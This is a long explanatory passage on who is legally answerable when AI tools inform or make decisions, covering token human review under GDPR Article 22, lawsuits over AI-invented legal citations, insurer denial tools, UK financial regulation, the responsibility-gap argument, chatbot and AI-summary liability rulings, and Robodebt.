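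New York's law therefore covers a recruiter who gives the score slightly more weight than the interview, but not one who gives them equal weight. Few recruiters could say exactly how much weight they gave a score. The employer is the first to judge whether the law applies, and it saves the cost of an audit if it concludes that the score had the same weight as the other factors.

### The tests side by side

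The Dutch, British and Californian tests all examine what the reviewer can do and does.

| | Dutch draft guidance | UK Act and regulator | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to overrule | Yes, and without fear of punishment | Yes, and it must be real | Yes, to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Understands the decision and, broadly, the algorithm | Understands the basis of the output | Can interpret and use the output |
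| Information | All relevant data, including data the AI did not use | Not specified in the Act | The output and other relevant information |
| Time | Enough for the decision, with no fixed minimum | Not specified in the Act | Not specified |
| Actual use of the power | Overrules when necessary, and the organisation checks | Active involvement, not a rubber stamp | Must review and analyse the information |

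The rules in Colorado and New York depend instead on how much the AI's output contributes to the decision. Under Colorado's 2024 wording, adding a better reviewer doesn't help a company escape the rules. In New York, it helps only if the AI's score then carries less weight.

Authority is the easiest of the five requirements for an employer to grant, because it takes one line in a job description. Time is the most expensive, and the legal texts specify it least. Suppose the recruiter has full authority and training but only 18 seconds per application. The Dutch regulator would probably object, given its concern about workload. Under the UK Act and California's rules, somebody would have to argue that 18 seconds is too short for anyone to review an application meaningfully.

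### Why a token reviewer is tempting

If human involvement exempts a decision from the rules, a company gains by appearing to have it. The employer could pay a recruiter for 400 hours of reading, or have the recruiter select all 8,000 rejections and click "confirm". In both cases, the records would show that a person approved the decisions.

Employers gain most from pretending that a human decides where the law bans automated decisions in principle. An EU employer that admits to mode B must find an exception or stop, while one with a token reviewer can claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. A UK employer gains less, because if it admits to automation it only has to provide the safeguards. But having a token reviewer click through the decisions still takes less work than informing 8,000 people and reviewing the cases of those who ask.

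Some employers may not realise whether their decisions count as solely automated. The UK regulator spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The regulator's impact assessment for the draft guidance, published in May, also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO (2026)).

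Regulators counter the incentive mainly by refusing to count token review. The EU guidelines, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes them, state that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". An employer that relied on the bulk click would therefore have made 8,000 automated decisions. It would probably also have failed to tell applicants about them, a separate breach and one of the two for which Uber was fined.

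Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the controller must also be able to show that it complies. The EU guidelines ask it to record, in an assessment of the risks to people's data, how much a person is involved and at what stage. The Dutch tax authority fell short because it couldn't always show that a meaningful review had happened.

SCHUFA also removes part of the benefit of adding a person who nearly always defers to the score. If a lender draws strongly on a credit agency's score, the score counts as the automated decision even when someone at the lender signs off, so the agency gains nothing from adding that person.

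These answers work only if somebody investigates, which is uncommon. The Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB statistics that PPC Land cites. The French drivers complained in 2020 and waited six years for a decision about deactivations that had begun in 2018. Complaining is harder for rejected applicants than for drivers who can't log in, because a rejection looks the same whether or not anyone read the application. In research that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

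Even under strict enforcement, a person could genuinely review a decision and still get it wrong. In the Pakistani trial, the AI's errors misled doctors who had training and time to check. A recruiter with similar training and time would probably satisfy the regulators, but could still wrongly reject the applicant with the career break without breaching Article 22.

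## Who is answerable when a person relied on a vendor's output?

Even when an employer has complied with Article 22, other areas of law determine who is answerable for a wrong rejection. They generally share the rule that people who adopt an AI's output as their own judgment are as answerable for it as if they had reached it unaided. For example, a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for everything in it.

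The rule exists mainly because the person who signed could have checked the output. The affected person usually couldn't, because they never saw it and may not know that anyone used AI. Letting professionals escape responsibility by blaming the software would most benefit those who checked least.

Reviewers rarely pay compensation themselves. Employers are normally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so a hospital usually pays for the mistakes of the doctors it employs. But professional discipline falls on the individual.

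### The four steps of a negligence claim

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and the person claiming compensation has to prove four things. Suppose a vendor's AI labels a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for six months.

1. **Duty:** The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care. Using AI doesn't remove it.
2. **Breach:** The radiologist did less than a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. A wrong reading isn't enough by itself. The AI matters most at this step, because a court would ask whether a careful radiologist would have examined the scan independently and known the tool's weaknesses.
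3. **Causation:** The patient would probably have avoided the harm if the radiologist had taken care.
4. **Damage:** The delay made the patient's illness or treatment worse.

Causation can be hard to prove when the complaint is that someone reviewed the AI's output poorly. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. If that rate applied here, a careful radiologist would probably have missed the tumour too, so the patient could lose even if the actual radiologist barely looked at the scan. A court would examine the particular scan rather than rely on an average. Still, the patient might have a better claim against the hospital for using a tool it hadn't tested.

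Negligence law is less useful to the rejected job applicant. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to impose a duty of care for purely financial losses, especially between strangers. Discrimination law is more promising because it can make an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody was careless or meant to discriminate. If marking down applicants for career breaks mostly harms women, the employer may have to justify the practice, however carefully the recruiter read each CV.

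### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The rule is easiest to apply to lawyers, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and a colleague signed the brief after checking its style but not its citations.

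The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He also penalised them for standing by the cases after the airline said it couldn't find them, and for submitting texts of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. He indicated that the outcome might have been quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

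The English High Court took the same approach in *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment covering two cases. In one, a barrister cited five rulings that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it without checking or invented the citations deliberately. In the other, 18 of the 45 rulings cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

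The court compared using AI for research to relying on a trainee's work, which a lawyer must also check. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that deliberately putting false material before a court could be a crime. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent such errors. A firm that gives its lawyers an AI tool but no time to check the citations may therefore also be answerable.

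These warnings haven't stopped the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases before the end of 2025, many involving people representing themselves. The database includes only cases where courts noticed and wrote about the problem, so we can't use it to estimate what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases.

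### The consultancy report that Deloitte partly refunded

Consultants may answer to their clients under a contract rather than to a court or professional regulator. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to the government's employment department. The report reviewed a system that automates penalties for people receiving unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

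Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version of the report, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o model supplied through Microsoft. The department said the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte had sold the report as its own work, so it answered for the errors even though another company's model had probably produced them.

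The client found out about the errors because an outside specialist read the references. The rejected applicant has no such outside check, because nobody publishes the recruiter's reasons.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor usually can't check an AI's advice as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. Courts therefore compare the doctor's decision with accepted medical practice. English law, for example, generally protects a doctor who did what a responsible body of doctors would have done, as long as the practice is logical.

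*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes how this approach applies to AI under US law. The table shows the four situations in which the doctor makes the wrong choice and the patient is harmed.

| The AI recommended | The advice was | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Wrong | Followed it | No |
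| Standard care | Right | Rejected it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejected it | No |

In each row, liability depends on whether the doctor departed from standard care, not on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. Doctors are therefore safest from liability when they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange recommendations, but it also discourages doctors from following the AI when its advice reflects information they lack.

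The table predicts how courts would apply existing law, and the answers could change as practice changes. If most radiologists come to use a second reading by AI, a radiologist who ignores one may depart from standard care. Juries may also judge doctors differently than the legal rules suggest, a possibility researchers have tested with mock jurors.

### Public officials must find out enough

English law places a separate duty on public officials to inform themselves before deciding. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute in which the education minister ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish selective schools. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

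Suppose a council buys a tool that flags benefit claims as probable fraud, and an official stops a claimant's payments because the tool gave a score of 90. The score is some evidence on whether the claimant broke the rules, but the official may also need to know what it measures, how often it is wrong and what the claimant says. An official who knows none of this would find it hard to show that they made reasonable inquiries.

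The Tameside duty, however, is not very demanding. The official has the main say in how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered the inquiries sufficient. An official who had read a sound test of the tool and looked at the claimant's file would probably meet the duty, even if the decision turned out to be wrong. A claimant who wins usually gets a new decision rather than compensation, and the new decision can be the same as the old one.

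The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Bridges* (2020), which concerned South Wales Police's use of facial recognition software from an outside supplier. The court applied the public sector equality duty rather than Tameside. That duty required the police to consider how a policy affects different groups, and the court found that they had never done enough to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court considered understandable, but this didn't excuse the police, who couldn't delegate their duty.

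The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. An officer who checks one match at a time can't see a pattern of bias, just as a recruiter can't when reading one CV at a time.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

In two US disputes over health insurance, the parties disagree about whether staff really made the decisions. The first concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns the tool's maker, naviHealth. Humana, a rival insurer, also used the tool, so it was in-house AI for UnitedHealth and third-party AI for Humana.

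Patients and their families sued both companies in late 2023, alleging that the insurers used the tool's estimates to cut off payment for nursing home care against the advice of the patients' doctors. The health news site STAT reported that managers told naviHealth's staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. An employee with that target can disagree with the prediction but has little freedom to depart from it.

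UnitedHealth says that the tool's estimate helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors, not the tool, decide coverage under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Humana also says it keeps a "human in the loop" and bases its decisions on medical judgment.

The best-known claim against UnitedHealth is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the lawsuit itself, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 10,000 patients were denied and 20 appealed, 18 successful appeals would produce a 90% rate but reveal little about the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. Still, the figures suggest that many wrongly denied patients never appeal.

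In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had told customers that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions, so a court can examine whether those staff made them without judging whether each patient needed more care.

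### Cigna's rapid denials

The second dispute concerns PxDx, a system that Cigna built itself. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment justified. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one doctor could sign 300,000 denials in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

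Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it speeds up payment of routine claims, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the reviews happen after treatment. The last point is fair, but if the claim is denied, the patient may have to pay for a test they have already had.

The patients suing Cigna argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and that approving a batch of denials without opening the files doesn't fulfill that promise. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. Neither that judge nor the one in Minnesota determined how much the staff decided, because at this stage judges mostly assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would amount to a valid claim.

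Both insurers defend themselves by saying that people made the decisions. If the evidence supports this, the claims about broken promises should fail. Otherwise, the insurers will be worse off for having told customers that doctors decide.

### Senior managers in British finance

Plaintiffs usually sue the organisation. Britain also makes individual managers at financial firms accountable for how their part of the business is run. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm gives each senior manager a written statement of their duties, and the regulators can act against a manager who didn't take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area of responsibility.

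Suppose a bank uses a vendor's tool for loan applications and, like the employer, gets 8,000 recommended refusals, 400 of them wrong. The regulators would be unlikely to pursue a manager over any single refusal. They would want to know whether the manager had the tool tested, gave loan officers enough time and acted on complaints.

More than one manager may have to answer for an error. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, attention will often fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But the firm doubts that the head of lending could avoid responsibility by blaming either of them, because the head of lending remains responsible for handling loan applications properly.

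The meaning of "reasonable steps" is much less clear. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a manager who introduces an AI tool after good test results and expert advice. The tool cuts waiting times from a month to two days and reaches the same outcome as before in 95% of cases, but it fails badly in the other 5%. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but thinks the point is still arguable under current rules.

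The answer should depend partly on what the manager in the example did about the 5%. The manager knew that some failures were unavoidable and put imperfect safeguards in place. If the failures were scattered and customers could get them corrected quickly, approving the tool looks reasonable. If they fell mostly on one group, and a few days of testing would have shown this, the average speed of everyone else's decisions is a poor defence for approving it.

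In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to settle some of this uncertainty with practical guidance, by the end of the year, on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. The committee also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description on behalf of the Bank of England, citing its model risk principles and regular discussions with firms. The FCA was responsible for answering the request for guidance on senior managers.

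### What the FCA has told managers

The FCA's first substantial answer came in July 2026 with a review of AI in consumer finance. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes five levels of autonomy and considers how well the regime works at each:

| Level | Who does what | The Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | A person and AI work together | Works effectively |
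| Consultant | AI recommends and a person decides | Works effectively, but may need people to challenge the AI |
| Approver | AI prepares and a person authorises | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | AI acts within limits and a person monitors | Control becomes hard to prove |

Decision support can be at the third level (consultant) or the fourth (approver). A loan officer who studies the application and treats the AI's view as advice is at the consultant level. One who opens a completed refusal and clicks "authorise" is at the approver level, where the review predicts difficulties. The software and the job title could be the same in both cases, so a manager needs to know how officers work to tell which level applies.

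The Mills Review recommends no new senior role for AI, and none of the respondents wanted to change the regime's basic model of accountability. The review also does not let firms or individuals shift accountability to a vendor. It states that they remain accountable "even where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026).

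HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry think it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. This objection is partly reasonable for bought-in tools, since most British firms don't report deep knowledge of them. But a manager can compare a model's refusals with those of experienced loan officers without understanding every calculation inside it. A manager who can't get that evidence from a vendor can decline to buy the tool.

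The review says clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about using autonomous AI, but it doesn't provide that guidance. CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's summary, describes the question as still open. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the government and regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

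On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. It covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins republished by LawFuel. Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported that it also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers.

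The report met the committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about how much it helps. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Latham & Watkins is more positive and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. Managers may have little time to work out what the examples mean for them. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn enforcement could follow failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms.

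### Can a token reviewer increase liability?

A company that adds a human reviewer to reduce its legal risk can increase that risk instead, in at least two ways. If it promises that a person decides and nobody really does, customers can sue over the promise, as in the insurance cases. Records of the reviewer's activity can also become evidence. If an employer's software records that a recruiter approved 8,000 rejections in ten minutes, a court can see that someone was in a position to check them but didn't.

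In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary published by a Harvard law journal, Htin argues that if the law requires a person to catch errors that people can't reliably catch, merely operating the system can become a breach of duty. He cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit during a simulated fire, although they had seen it malfunction earlier.

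His argument is stronger for laws that specifically require effective oversight than for ordinary negligence. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a recruiter doesn't breach a duty by missing an error that a careful recruiter would also have missed. The employer might still be negligent for relying on a safeguard it should have known wouldn't work.

Token review can still protect a company if nobody investigates. The nH Predict and Cigna lawsuits relied on reporting about how staff worked, and few rejected applicants will have such evidence. Token review therefore increases a company's liability mainly when somebody obtains records of how its reviewers worked.

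### Should the reviewer carry the blame?

Htin warns that the reviewer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for a badly designed system, a role others call a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Social workers in child protection face a similar problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule a risk score and a child is hurt, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

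Responsibility is hard to assign in the safety driver's case. The driver chose to watch a programme when the job was to stay alert, but the company could have foreseen that a person with nothing to do for hours would stop paying attention. Both could have prevented the death. A recruiter with 18 seconds per application has a much better excuse than the driver, because no amount of effort would make the review adequate.

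To decide what care is reasonable, Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it doesn't take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

When a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side should include only the harm the precaution would prevent. The employer can compare three precautions, assuming a recruiter costs £20 an hour and ignoring any correct rejections the recruiter overrules. The numbers of errors corrected are invented.

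| Precaution | Cost | Errors corrected, of 400 | Cost per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 8,000 for three minutes each | £8,000 | 100 | £80 |
| Glance at all 8,000 for 18 seconds each | £800 | 8 | £100 |
| Test the tool, find the career-break problem and recheck those applicants | £800 | 150 | About £5 |

If losing the chance of this job costs an applicant £1,000 on average, each of the three precautions is worth taking on its own. But an employer that pays for 18-second glances and never tests the tool has spent £800 on the wrong precaution. The manager who designed the process is responsible for that choice, and the recruiter may not have the authority to order a test.

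The same reasoning answers one of Htin's harder examples. He imagines a hospital using AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, and argues that the burden of checking each result "approaches infinity". This is true for a doctor looking at a single scan, but the hospital can check the tool with limited effort by running it on old scans from patients whose later diagnoses it knows.

Htin proposes that an organisation should be held negligent if it gives someone a reviewing role without designing the work around what people can do. In high-stakes uses, reviewers might have to record their own reasoning before they see the AI's score, and the system should show when its output is uncertain. Employers should also train reviewers on cases where the AI fails, just as US railway rules require staff to learn the limits of automatic train controls. He would also place duties on developers and presume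 them negligent when their AI causes harm that nobody can explain.

These proposals put responsibility on the people who can change the reviewer's working conditions, but the evidence that the proposals would reduce errors is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training. A firm could also buy the training and still allow reviewers 18 seconds per case. The measured share of errors that an employer's reviewers catch would give a court better evidence of reasonable care than a training certificate.

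A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to check the output and didn't is still answerable for relying on it. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* could have looked up the citations in an afternoon. A recruiter with three minutes, an open CV and permission to overrule the tool is in a similar position, at least for errors visible on the page.

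## Who is answerable when no person decided?

In mode B, the applicant with the three-year career break gets a rejection email that nobody at the employer has read. People who sue over an error usually point to someone's carelessness, such as a radiologist who barely looked at a scan. In this case, no person was involved at the moment of the error. The recruiter never saw the application, and the vendor's programmers had finished their work months earlier.

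Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for the errors an AI makes when it decides alone, but courts have mostly made the organisation that used the system answer for them.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use this idea to decide whom to hold responsible. People know how candles behave, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

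Matthias argues that this breaks down for machines that learn, for five reasons:

1. Programmers lose control over what they make. They can test a neural network, but they can't read what it has learned.
2. The machine's behaviour depends increasingly on where people use it, and less on its original program.
3. To adapt, the machine has to keep learning while in use, which means making mistakes.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it has better information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
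5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same tasks.

It follows that some errors are outside anyone's control, and blaming a person for them would be unjust. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and missing an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

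Matthias also considers two obvious replies. One is to have an expert check every output, but he points out that some machines, such as a system for diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas, exist because no expert is available. The other is that the machine is statistically reliable. He answers that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that does not rule out a particular error.

### Who had control before the error

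The argument is weaker for the screening tool than for the lift. Many commercial models stay fixed between updates, so the vendor and the employer can test the version that will screen the applicants. The employer could also have supervised the tool by having a recruiter read all 8,000 recommended rejections, at a cost of £8,000. It may have had good reasons not to spend the money, but a manager can answer for that decision.

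Statistics are also more useful than Matthias allows. If the employer knows that 5% of the tool's rejections are wrong, it can expect about 400 errors, even though it can't tell which applicants they will affect. Negligence law doesn't require more foresight than that. A bus company that never checks its brakes can be liable to an injured pedestrian it couldn't have identified beforehand.

Responsibility can therefore move to the people who chose, tested, set up and monitored the system. The vendor could have compared the scores of similar applicants with and without career breaks. The employer could have asked for that comparison before buying the tool, and whoever set the cut-off at 60 could have read a sample of applications just below it. Matthias accepts part of this reply. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he considers that separate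 from responsibility for the particular error. An injured person may be able to claim compensation either way.

This reply fails if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the vendor and the employer tested the tool thoroughly and checked a sample of rejections every week, but the tool still made a mistake that no sensible test would have found. Nobody deserves blame for that. Blame is also hard to assign when many people each made a small mistake, such as an installer who kept a default setting and a manager who assumed someone else had checked it.

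### Liability without a culprit

Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still have to pay. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has several ways to hold an organisation liable without identifying a careless person:

- A court can find that the organisation as a whole failed to take reasonable care.
- It can treat the system's output as the organisation's own statement or act.
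- It can order the organisation to stop doing something, or to return money it had no right to take, without asking whether anyone was careless.
- It can award compensation under strict liability, though usually only for particular kinds of harm.

The rule that employers pay for their employees' negligence is less useful here, because it requires an employee to have been negligent. Society can also share the cost through taxes or insurance, which Matthias notes it does for accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund for wrongly rejected applicants could work the same way, but it would give the employer little reason to fix the tool unless the employer had to contribute more when it made more errors.

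### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

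Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

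Moffatt's claim still depended on fault. It was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that costs someone money when they reasonably rely on it. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't name a careless employee. He also couldn't explain what had caused the error, because the airline hadn't told him what kind of chatbot it was.

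He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline defended itself poorly, for example by relying on contract terms without supplying a copy. A company with records of careful testing would have a better defence.

### A clinic with a bought-in chatbot

Rivers didn't say who had built Air Canada's chatbot, but a German case from May 2026 involved an outside supplier. A consumer association sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had told users that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had that qualification. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the clinic's defence that the chatbot was a third party.

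The clinic said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate texts from the clinic, and that the chatbot answered autonomously. The court held that the clinic was also responsible for the contractor's work. It noted that after the complaint, the clinic easily got the chatbot reprogrammed to stop making such claims. This showed that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, even though it couldn't predict each answer.

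The court accepted less control than Matthias requires. By its reasoning, an employer that can change the screening tool's settings or switch it off would struggle to argue that it had no control over the rejections. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

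### Google's AI summaries

Two weeks later, on 28 May, a Munich court ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The first source cited in the summary didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

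German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's content only if they failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. As the court noted, the publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so the old rule might have left the publishers with nobody to sue.

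Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The summary looked like a complete answer and had no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

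The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such an order doesn't require fault, but compensation might have required it. The court did not decide whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because Google hadn't checked this one even after the publishers complained.

Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the view that companies own what their AI says. A Berlin court disagreed four days after the Munich judgment. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand that the summaries come from other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

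The Munich case is a limited guide to third-party AI because Google built the system it used. The court relied on the fact that only Google could influence both the feature and its algorithms. In the hiring example, the employer decides whether to use the tool, but the vendor controls the model.

All three cases also concern false statements, and a rejection email may contain none. The applicant can cite the cases to rebut the excuse that the software did it, but must still show that the rejection broke a law, such as a ban on discrimination or the limits on automated decisions in Article 22.

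### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, automated decisions on a very large scale. It used a simple calculation, not AI. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

This calculation, known as income averaging, is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and spends six months on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, the government could demand money they didn't owe.

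The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Ground News' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives as a result. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone wasn't enough to establish a debt.

The government settled a class action in 2020 for more than A$1.8 billion, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Refunds and about A$112 million in further payments account for less than half of that, so most of the rest was probably debts that the government stopped pursuing. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement, worth A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each.

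Few individuals faced consequences. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the scheme awaited Cabinet approval, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. Both officials had retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

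The findings against the two officials were for misleading other people in government, not for any of the wrong debts. The government had to return the money anyway, so the scheme's victims didn't need to identify a culprit. But they waited years for full compensation, and hardly anyone answered personally for the harm.

Responsibility for Robodebt was hard to assign because many people had helped to design, approve and defend the scheme. Matthias attributes the responsibility gap to machines that nobody can predict, but Robodebt was completely predictable, and anyone who tried the calculation on a seasonal worker would have seen the problem. An employer using a fully explainable tool could also find responsibility hard to assign.

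### Should AI count as the deployer's agent?

The essay *AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for errors by writers it hires and is bound by contracts its representatives sign in its name. If it could escape liability by using AI instead, it would have a reason to replace people with AI even when the AI was less careful.

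The essay also stresses how many errors AI can make. It estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That is a maximum, because it assumes every search produces a summary.

Making the deployer answer is simple for the affected person, who usually knows which employer rejected them but not which vendor supplied the tool. It also puts pressure on the organisation that can stop using the tool. But there are several objections:

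- **AI can't be negligent.** A court could judge its output by what a careful recruiter would have done, but careful recruiters also make mistakes. The rejected applicant might then be no better off than if a person had made the error.
- **It isn't always clear who deployed the agent.** The essay discusses a plan by Visa and OpenAI for agents that shop on a customer's behalf. If the agent buys the wrong thing, Visa could say that the customer deployed it, and ordinary agency rules might then make the customer pay.
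- **The deployer may not be able to fix the problem.** A small employer can't retrain a vendor's model. It can still test the tool or stop using it, and a contract may let it recover its losses from the vendor.
- **Companies may become too cautious.** Grünecker, a law firm, argues that holding search engines liable for every AI answer could lead them to block lawful content. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable, but thinks it would be good if Google had to make harmful errors extremely rare.

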